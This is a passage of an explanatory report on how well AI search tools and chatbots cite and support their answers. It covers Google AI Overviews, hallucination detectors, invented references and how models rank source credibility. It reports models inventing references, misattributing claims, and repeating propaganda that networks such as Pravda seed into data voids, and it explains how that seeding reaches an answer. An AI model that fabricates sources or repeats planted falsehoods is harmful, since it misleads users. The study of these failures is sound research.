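The 54 percent is calculated from the other two October figures. The same calculation for February gives 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40, which matches Oumi's published 39 percent apart from rounding. Between October and February, Google's answers became more accurate, but the share that a reader could fully confirm from the cited passages fell by about 15 percentage points.

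An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if the passages backed every claim in it. The 56 percent therefore includes overviews with a well-sourced answer and an unsourced aside, so it overstates how often readers could not check the fact they had asked for. But the asides also matter. In an example from Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, an overview gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a baseball player, but the wrong date of death. Whether such an answer is correct depends on which of the two the user wanted.

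Across all the overviews, the passages supported 67 percent of claims. If every overview had five claims, each with an independent 67 percent chance of being supported, only about 14 percent of overviews (0.67⁵) would be fully supported. The real share was much higher, so either the overviews were very short or the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of them. If Gemini 3 writes longer overviews than Gemini 2 did, more of them will contain an unsupported claim even if each claim is as well sourced as before.

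### Google's objections and the study's weak points

Google's spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He said SimpleQA contains some wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own selection of about a quarter of the questions, with checked answers. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3 points of each other. That suggests the faulty answers make little difference to the 91 percent that Oumi counted as correct, although 3 points would be a third of the remaining 9 percent.

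Oumi has no good reply to the objection that its test questions differ from real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rate should be higher than for ordinary searches. This undermines the most quoted result, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure comes from Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, 9 percent of which is 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

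The Times also compared Oumi's results with Google's finding that Gemini 3 was wrong 28 percent of the time. That figure appears to come from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified (Google DeepMind, 2025). The model answered those questions without searching, so the score can't be used to check the accuracy of a product that searches first.

The finding about support has weaknesses that Google's objections do not cover. Oumi sells tools for building detectors like HallOumi++, so it has an interest in showing that people need them. Its staff checked the detector by hand on 25 accurate overviews and reported no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. Three percent of 25 is less than one, so the rates must be for individual claims, but Oumi does not say how many claims it checked or which kind of mistake it counts as a false positive.

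Oumi also excluded any overview with a link that did not point to a specific passage the software could find. The 56 percent therefore covers only some of the 4,326 searches, and the excluded overviews may be better or worse supported. For the overviews Oumi kept, the detector received the cited passage and the page's title and address, but not the whole page. It would have counted a claim as unsupported if the support appeared only further down the page. The Times wrote that the linked websites did not completely support the answers, but Oumi tested only the passages.

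### Right answers with useless sources

When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's overview gave the year as 1987. A newspaper report from the day after the opening confirms that it was 1986. The overview linked to three pages. A Facebook page had photographs that Marley's daughter had posted of a visit, but no opening date. A travel blog was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987. These pages would have been just as little help in checking the answer if Google had given the correct year.

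Chatbots can produce such answers because the fact and the link can come from different sources. A model may draw a fact from its training data and link to a page on the same subject that a search returned. It may also take the fact from one retrieved page and link to another. Oumi could not see which text Google had given Gemini, so it could not distinguish these cases.

An answer can also contradict the page it cites. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction. A reader who opened that link would have caught the error, whereas none of the Marley links would have settled the date.

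The kind of site an answer cites is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong. Facebook was the second most cited source in Oumi's test, but Google cited it almost as often in accurate answers (5 percent) as in inaccurate ones (7 percent).

### How programs check a text against a document

Detectors like Oumi's usually split a text into claims, find the passages that bear on each claim, and judge whether those passages support it. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) shows why splitting matters with a summary of an interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence makes four claims, because the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each cover both weather and labour. In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse about weather and rejected only the one about labour.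 The claim that experts disagree about weather therefore has no support, so the sentence fails.

Checking every claim separately is expensive. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments. Tang and colleagues trained a small model to check claims more cheaply. For part of its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences read together, then rewrote them without one of those sentences so that they no longer supported the fact. The small model roughly matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost, without first splitting sentences into claims. The method works only when a single document can support each claim, so it would fail on the example about Arizona's primary, which needs both D and E, unless someone joined the two pages.

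LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a test that the same team created for such programs. Each item pairs a document with a claim that human experts have labelled as supported or unsupported. A false claim counts as supported if the document contains it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50.

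*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) describes a system that checks whether a document supports a claim. The system asks two fast models closed questions about each part of the claim, and brings in a slower, more capable model unless both are confident that the document supports it. It starts from even odds of support and adjusts them after each answer. For example, an answer that is three times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one would move the odds from even to 3 to 1. The system caps how far any one answer can move the odds, and it counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it.

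GauntletScore scored 79.5 on the test's 29,320 claims, level with the best published system. On a sample of about a tenth of the claims, the slower model alone, asked one question per claim, scored 79.6 and the full system scored 80.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they stopped changing the system before the test and released its verdict on every claim, so others can recompute the score. In normal use the system also searches for its own evidence, a harder task that this test doesn't measure.

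GauntletScore's average score was near 80, which means it wrongly rejected 18 percent of supported claims and accepted 23 percent of unsupported ones. It did worst on long answers to experts' questions, where it scored 60 and the leading systems did no better. The human labels are part of what limits these scores, since people also disagree about what a passage supports.

These error rates help to judge Oumi's results. On the part of the test that uses answers from the search chatbots Liu and colleagues studied, GauntletScore accepted 86 percent of supported claims and caught 69 percent of unsupported ones. If HallOumi++ is only as accurate, and 34 percent of the claims in Google's overviews lack support, it would flag 0.69 × 34 + 0.14 × 66 ≈ 33 percent of claims, which is what Oumi found. The unsupported claims it missed would nearly cancel the supported claims it wrongly flagged, so Oumi's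 figure for individual claims would be about right even with a mediocre detector.

The 39 percent figure for whole answers is less firm than the 67 percent. If the detector has an 86 percent chance of accepting each supported claim, it would pass a fully supported overview with five claims only about 47 percent of the time and wrongly fail it the rest. HallOumi++ may be much more accurate than this, as Oumi's hand check suggests, but Oumi has not released it for others to test. The 39 percent is therefore better read as a rough minimum.

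### Summarising a given text

A model that searches the web may fail because it found the wrong pages. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector called HHEM, avoids this problem by giving each model the text to summarise. Its leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and politics. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage and to infer nothing. HHEM then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

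Hobbs and Hinson report the leaderboard's results for October 22, 2026. The latest models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) hallucinated in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did better than all four at 5.6 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. An older model also did better than a newer one when Vectara launched the current version of the leaderboard. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with 3.3 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent.

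Newer models don't necessarily score better, because the test rewards staying within the article more than knowing facts. If an article mentions "the prime minister" and the summary adds the right name, the summary is more informative but breaks the rules. A model that knows more has more to add, and one that reasons before answering has more chances to draw conclusions that aren't in the article. Vectara found hallucination rates above 10 percent for several reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer summaries also have more room for error, and one unsupported sentence may be enough to fail a summary.

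Some of the difference between models could also come from the detector. If HHEM wrongly fails even 5 percent of good summaries, that would account for most of GPT-4.1's rate, and if it wrongly fails some writing styles more often than others, that could change the ranking. Vectara keeps the articles private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's results. The leaderboard is reasonable evidence that current models still add material that isn't in the text they are summarizing, but it does not measure how much of that material is false.

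### Links and support in AI research tools

Deep research tools run many searches and write long reports with dozens of links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a study for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research tools. They checked existence, relevance and support, but not identity. A language model judged relevance and support after the team had calibrated it against human reviews.

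| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and looked relevant, but about half of the cited pages did not support the claims they were cited for. More searching made this worse. When GPT-5.4 could make at most two calls to its search tools, 79 percent of its citations supported the claims, but at 150 calls only 17 percent did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent.

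The measured levels of support are probably too low. If a paragraph had one link at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every earlier sentence without a link, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. The judge of relevance was also given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of support had the same limit, it would have missed facts further down. These problems could also explain part of the decline in support with more searching, if longer reports have more sentences per link.

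Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where three open-source report-writing tools introduce claims that their sources don't support. In these tools, one model summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a coordinating model writes or assembles the report. The team compared what each model wrote with what it had received. Models that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of sentences, while the model in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent.

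Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 85 percent began with the coordinating model. Only about 31 percent of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the material the model had received supported the sentence, but the link was missing or incomplete, or the material had arrived without one. The method is approximate, as its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of 50 sentences. The team raised citation recall by 5 points by telling the coordinating model not to use unsourced material and replacing the notes with passages copied from the pages.

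In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 5 to 18 percent of the links cited by ten models and research tools did not open. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never saved a copy. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of all links were invented, though the archive is incomplete and some of these pages may have existed.

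Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research tools invent links more often than ordinary chatbots with search (10.7 percent of links, compared with 4.8 percent). But they tested only two such tools, and Google's supplied almost three-quarters of the two tools' links. Google's tool invented 13.3 percent of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, which is below the average for ordinary chatbots, so the difference depends more on the product than on the type of tool.

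Dead links are also the easiest fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks whether a link opens, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1 percent for each model. The program does not check whether the page supports the answer, so a model could replace a dead link with a live but useless one.

A tool can also cite real works that have nothing to do with the subject, which a check for invented references would rarely catch. *BizSage* (2026), written by the developers of a business research tool, checked the references in 20 reports from each of several systems. It found no invented references among the 894 from the developers' own tool and five from a rival, InternAgent-1.5. However, about 40 percent of the rival's real references came from unrelated fields.

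### References written from memory

Models invent far more references when they cannot search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers and asked models to supply it. In 55.4 percent of 24,518 responses, the title the model gave matched no paper in four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3 percent.

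Many of the other references contained details that did not match the cited paper. Some paired a real title with the wrong identifier, such as a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the number of an orthodontics paper. Where at least one identifier was right, the journal and year almost always were too, but the list of authors was right only 52 percent of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each identified a real paper in about 77 percent of responses, so someone who only looked up the titles would have rated them equally. Among those papers, Opus got the authors right 79 percent of the time and Sonnet only 29 percent.

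Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of invented references, 10.2 percent, largely because it declined to answer 52 percent of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21 percent of its references. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them, so even an accurate reference might have been useless to a reader.

Comparing citations across models can filter out many invented ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examines 69,557 citations from ten models and finds that 16.5 percent were accurate. Among citations that at least three models agreed on, 95.6 percent were accurate. This fits the earlier finding that guesses vary from one attempt to the next while well-known facts recur. The filter probably also discards real but obscure papers that only one model cites.

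Some invented references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Even before chatbots became common, some titles could not be found because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the team counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, invented references made up 1.9 percent of references in a large collection of social science preprints and 0.3 percent in a sample of medical journals. A title search cannot detect invented co-authors, so the total number of faulty references is higher.

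These shares are far below the 35 percent that Topaz and colleagues found for recent models, presumably because authors take most references from elsewhere or check them. Later checks catch few of the invented references that remain. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85 percent of the invented references were still there. The numbers may still be rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

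## How models judge which outlets and organisations to trust

A linked page can fully support a chatbot's answer and still be unreliable, which makes the answer unreliable too. When a chatbot searches the web and finds pages that disagree, its answer has to follow some of them and not others, so it in effect ranks sources, even if nobody gave it a ranking.

A source's credibility is its record of getting things right. That record is a reason to expect a claim to be true before anyone has checked it, but good outlets make mistakes and poor ones are sometimes right. NPR's caption about chatbot users gave about half the true figure. The *National Enquirer*, a US tabloid, broke the story of the politician John Edwards's affair, which mainstream outlets at first declined to pursue. Lai (2026) gives this example in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*

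NewsGuard's journalists rate news sites on nine criteria, which add up to a score from 0 to 100. A score above 60 generally marks a trustworthy site, according to *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data* (2026). *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that the score applies to the whole site and does not measure the accuracy of any one article.

### The cues available to a model

A model may have learned an outlet's reputation from its training text, which probably contains a lot about the BBC and very little about a county newspaper. When it searches, it can also use the order of the results, each page's web address and style, and whether the pages agree. All of these can mislead. Anyone can register an address that sounds like a newspaper's or copy a newspaper's style. Agreement is strong evidence only if the pages got their information separately, rather than copying it from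 the same press release.

*CRED-1* (2026), a public dataset of website ratings, combines several cues in a formula:

score = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × Iffy.news rating + 0.15 × fact-check record + 0.05 × popularity + 0.05 × age

Each cue runs from 0 to 1. The category is 0 for a fake news site, 0.5 for a mixed one and 1 for a reliable one. For example, a mixed site might have an Iffy.news rating of 0.5, one claim in its fact-check record (0.82), a popularity rank of 1,000 (0.5) and an age of at least 20 years (1). Its score would be 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.123 + 0.025 + 0.05 ≈ 0.52. Popularity and age can each change the score by only 0.05, so it mostly reflects the opinion of whoever assigned the category. This makes the score hard to manipulate but of little use for a very new site.

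Language models also respond strongly to an outlet's name. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of six articles on everyday subjects under the mastheads of eight outlets, then asked models that can read images whether each screenshot showed a credible, trustworthy news source. In the model they studied most closely, the odds of "yes" over "no" were highest for *The New York Times*, at about 550 to 1, and lowest for the *National Enquirer*, at 1 to 100. The order of the eight outlets closely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another rating service, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be the same order). With only eight outlets, this estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could be as low as 0.26.

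Liao and Cao also varied the articles' sourcing and found that a respected masthead outweighed warning signs in the text. They conclude that models may defer to a source's identity over the evidence in the article. But they asked the models about the source, and the masthead is the best evidence about that. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a better test.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that models chose news stories largely by outlet rather than content. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that models judged identical texts differently when told who wrote them, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. The university's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests asking a model to judge a text twice, with and without the source, which would at least show how much the name affected the judgment.

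### How models' ratings compare with experts'

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets, and the models could rate most of them. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and those of human experts, a moderate match. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets. Larger models often declined for lack of information, while smaller ones were more likely to make something up.

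Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models recognised 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets but were too harsh on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32 percent of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. Much of what NewsGuard checks, such as how an outlet corrects its mistakes, may not be visible on a homepage.

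The models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues compared 40 outlets for each combination of leaning and rating, so the skew did not come from one side having more unreliable outlets. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training text, and that this leads models to confuse ordinary right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites. The skew is measured against NewsGuard's ratings, so any political lean in those ratings would change its size.

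The same team argues that models imitate the experts' verdicts without following their procedure, and calls the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Their best evidence is that the models achieved most of their agreement with NewsGuard from an outlet's web address alone, without reading any of its journalism. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini had 0.77 and 0.79.

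Ratings based on remembered reputation still have some value. A reputation summarises what other people have written about an outlet, and professional fact-checkers also look at what others say about a site. But those other people include the experts themselves. MBFC publishes its ratings, so part of a model's agreement with experts may come from their verdicts in its training data. Judging by reputation works least well for new or obscure sites that nobody has written about, which are also the sites where such judgements are most needed.

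Loru and colleagues also had 50 volunteers and a set of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents follow the same steps to assess Italian news sites. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparency about ownership highly, as a professional would, whereas the volunteers rarely chose it and paid more attention to tone and writing. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, the agents rejected every unreliable outlet but also many reliable ones, while the volunteers' verdicts bore no clear relation to NewsGuard's. The rankings and verdicts cannot establish whether people reason about accuracy while models only match patterns, as Loru and colleagues think.

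### Distrust of entertainment news

Some models are also more likely to mistake a true story for a fake one when it is entertainment news rather than hard news. Lai gave four models the text of 1,421 true entertainment stories and 379 true hard-news stories from the GossipCop dataset and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 labelled 20.9 percent of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1 percent of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 17.5 percent of the entertainment stories and 7.4 percent of the hard news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes, at about the same rate for both kinds of story.

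Writing style does not seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, the share that GPT-5.2 labelled fake rose from 22 to 32 percent, while DeepSeek's stayed at 10 percent. Lai then examined the explanations for 85 mistakes. In 29 of them the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, in 21 it treated entertainment journalism itself as unreliable, and in 6 it did both. The rest were unclear.

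The first of these explanations partly reflects the design of the test. The models had no web access and had to answer "real" or "fake", so they could not abstain when they were unable to confirm a story, such as a celebrity's divorce. With a third option, they might have abstained in some of the cases that produced false alarms.

DeepSeek made 249 mistakes, 94 of which disappeared when Lai ran the same prompt again. Telling the model to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected 77 of the remaining 155, with no detectable loss in its ability to spot fake stories. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because some of the 77 might also have disappeared on another run of the original prompt. In a pilot, the same instruction corrected 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 mistakes and introduced 7 new ones.

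### How planted pages reach an answer

Judging sources by reputation gives a model little protection when almost no reputable source has written about a subject. Propagandists can use these gaps, known as data voids, and the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, is one example. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and NewsGuard believes its main audience is chatbots rather than people.

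Seeding works best with a claim that no established outlet has reported, because few other pages will contain its key words. The network spreads the claim across many pages. When someone asks a chatbot about it, the search query contains the same key words, and the planted pages are the closest match. The model then receives several pages that agree and may look unrelated. Unless it recognises the sites or treats the claim as doubtful, it will probably repeat the claim. AI companies' crawlers may also collect the pages for training, and the claim can then affect answers even without a search.

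Fact-checks can provide information that models otherwise lack. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the others, according to researchers including Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich. Some of that gap may arise because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims that news outlets also cover.

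NewsGuard's results suggest that seeding works well. In its 2025 test, ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 percent of the time, and seven of them cited the network's articles, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025). In 2024, NewsGuard tested claims from a different Russian network, which ran 167 sites with names like the "Boston Times". Chatbots repeated the claims in 181 of 570 responses, including 29 that carried a disclaimer, according to a summary on the website of BHRRC, a business and human rights group.

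Other researchers have found few citations of the Pravda network outside narrow topics, and see a shortage of reliable pages as the main problem. This is compatible with the high repetition rate NewsGuard found, because NewsGuard tests falsehoods that the network is known to spread, and most users will never ask about them. A high rate also does not show that the network caused the repetition, since the same claims may circulate on social media and in Russian state media. NewsGuard's business is rating sources, so it has some interest in the more alarming interpretation.

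A later NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), offers a better view of data voids. It tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated the falsehoods when asked neutral questions or questions that assumed the claim was true.

| Subject of the false claim | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
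|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

The subject of a claim made a bigger difference than its language, which Lin and Blachez emphasise. Even in English, chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan more than twice as often as claims about the West. The likely reason, which the audit also gives, is that few international outlets cover local news in Taiwan, so Chinese state media supply much of what a search finds. With only five claims on each subject, those about Taiwan may also have happened to be harder.

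Chatbots can repeat fewer falsehoods in the local language when local coverage is good. According to Euronews, the French newspaper *Les Echos* reported that Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France and the Macrons 58 percent of the time in English and 31 percent in French.

NewsGuard also counts refusals to answer as failures. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but does not spread the falsehood, so the Chinese chatbots repeated propaganda less than 53 percent of the time.

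### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's failure rate is more informative when compared with that of the tool people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard made this comparison in the August 2026 test mentioned earlier, which NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes. They took 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions in English about each. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed that it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

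In mid-July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and the AI summaries from the first three. It then checked whether each AI answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

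Chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent, Abu-Fadel reports, and the remaining answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Search engines failed more often, on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15 percent, even though they were held to a generous standard. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically.

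The size of their lead is uncertain. The questions came from only 15 narratives, and Yandex may account for a large share of the search failures. If it produced half of them, the other three engines failed only 10 percent of the time. Muddled answers also matter. For example, a Meta AI answer attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and the answer didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

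NPR did not test why chatbots did better than search engines, but differences in how they work offer a plausible explanation. A search engine looks for pages that match the question, and a question that assumes a falsehood matches pages that spread it. A chatbot can dispute the false premise. It can also compare sources, as ChatGPT did when it traced the figures for a supposed Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots had found him a debunk that existed only in Turkish. Better sources probably don't explain the difference, because AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them.

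The AI summaries also debunked most of the narratives, but they left them unchallenged more often than chatbots or ordinary search results did. A summary has less room to question a premise, and if it follows the top few results closely, it will repeat their mistakes and hide the better links below. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing's summaries failed more often than not, but this result is tentative because the published counts imply there were only 9 to 14 of them.

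Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The questions do not represent ordinary searches, so the test cannot measure how often people encounter propaganda, but it does show what happens when someone who has already encountered it looks it up.

### Fixed lists of trusted sources

Limiting chatbots to approved sites, or blocking known bad ones, may not stop them from repeating false claims. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot, Vibe, relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy domains. But in the audit of pro-China claims, Vibe repeated falsehoods 38 percent of the time across the two languages, close to the worst result. One answer cited Xinhua, China's state news agency, for the false claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net for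 a similar claim. That site belongs to a group of 13 that French authorities have linked to Chinese state media employees, and a blacklist can block such sites only after someone has exposed them.

Blocking Xinhua would have prevented Mistral's mistake, but Xinhua is a good source for the Chinese government's official position. Its reliability depends on the claim, which also matters when counting citations to state media. A study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 percent of chatbots' responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). Citation counts should distinguish an answer that cites Russian state television for what the Kremlin announced from one that cites it for who shelled a monastery.

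A partisan think tank with an official-sounding name may not be on a list of news sites. Suppose an advocacy group calls itself the Federal Institute for Ballot Standards. A model with no record of the group has little but the name to go on, so it may take the group for a government agency. People make this kind of mistake too, as an experiment with a misleadingly named medical group found. The institute's tax filings might show who funds it. Even then, rejecting everything the institute publishes would be a mistake if its table of ballot deadlines links each date to the right statute, but its opinion on whether those deadlines encourage fraud deserves much less weight.

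The list also fails when a reputable outlet accurately quotes a false statement. Suppose Reuters reports that a minister said unemployment had halved, and a chatbot writes "unemployment has halved, according to Reuters". The chatbot has a trusted source and a working link, but it attributes the minister's claim to Reuters. A rating of Reuters can't reveal this mistake, which is the same kind Gemini made when it listed the broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics.

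## Tracing a claim to its primary source

A reader who finds the record behind a claim does not have to rely on an outlet's reputation. A primary source is the record closest to the fact, such as a law, an official register or a full recording. A secondary source, such as a news story or an encyclopedia article, describes or summarises a primary one.

The same document can be a primary source for one claim and a poor source for another. A ministry's press release is a primary source for what the ministry said, but it does not prove that the ministry was right. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned the public about archive references that chatbots had invented (Library Learning Space, 2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* is a primary source for how to search its archives. The ICRC also asserts in the notice that AI tools "always produce an answer", but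 it has no special authority on how these tools behave, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions in Kalai and colleagues' test.

Official summaries of the law need the same care. The explanatory note to *The Voter Identification Regulations 2022* lists the British polls at which voters must show photo ID, but it is marked at the top as not part of the Regulations. If the two disagreed, the Regulations would apply.

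### Which record settles which claim

| Claim about | Record that settles it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule requires | The statute or regulation in force on the relevant date | How officials apply it in practice |
| Who holds an office or is standing for one | The official register, certified result or list of nominations | Changes since the last update |
| What a court decided | The docket (the court's list of filings and orders in a case) and the judgment itself | Whether a higher court later reversed it |
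| Who owns a company, or what it earned | The company's filings | Whether the company filed the truth |
| What someone said | The full recording or transcript | Whether the statement is true |
| A published statistic | The dataset, with its definitions | Whether the method of collecting it was sound |
| What a web page contained in the past | A dated copy in a web archive | Edits made between one copy and the next |

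### A procedure in seven steps

The International Fact-Checking Network asks signatories of its code of principles, who include many fact-checking organisations, to use primary sources wherever suitable ones exist and to check the key parts of a claim against more than one source. For claims about institutions, a checker can do this in seven steps.

1. State the claim so that it could be false. "Scotland is strict about ID" could mean almost anything, but "voters must show photo ID" is either right or wrong.
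2. Fix the date and the jurisdiction. Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature depends on the year, and most voting rules depend on the place.
3. Name the body responsible for the record. This may not be the body that publicises it.
4. Find the record without using the chatbot's link. The link often comes from the same search as the answer, so a page that misled the model can seem to confirm what it wrote. If the search leads to an unfamiliar site, see what other sources say about whoever runs it (lateral reading).
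5. Read the passage in context, including the definitions, the exceptions and the heading it falls under.
6. Check that the record is current, or that it was in force on the date in the claim.
7. Write down what the record established and what it did not.

Opening the chatbot's link after the fourth step is still useful, because it may show where an error came from.

### Photo ID in Scottish Parliament elections

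Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before Scotland voted in May 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026) reports that the errors Demos found included wrong information about whether voters had to bring ID. Voters did not need photo ID for this election, so the error was probably telling them that they did.

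One version of the claim that could be proved false is "To get a ballot paper at a polling station in the Scottish Parliament election on 7 May 2026, a voter had to show photo ID." This wording leaves out postal voters, who prove their identity with their signature and date of birth.

The wording specifies the date, but "Scotland" is not precise enough as a jurisdiction, because the same voter follows different rules depending on which parliament is being elected. The explanatory notes to the *Elections Act 2022*, the UK law that introduced photo ID in Great Britain, list the laws for each type of election. For the Scottish Parliament, they name the Scotland Act 1998 and an order from 2015. A checker can therefore use the type of election to find the right law without a chatbot.

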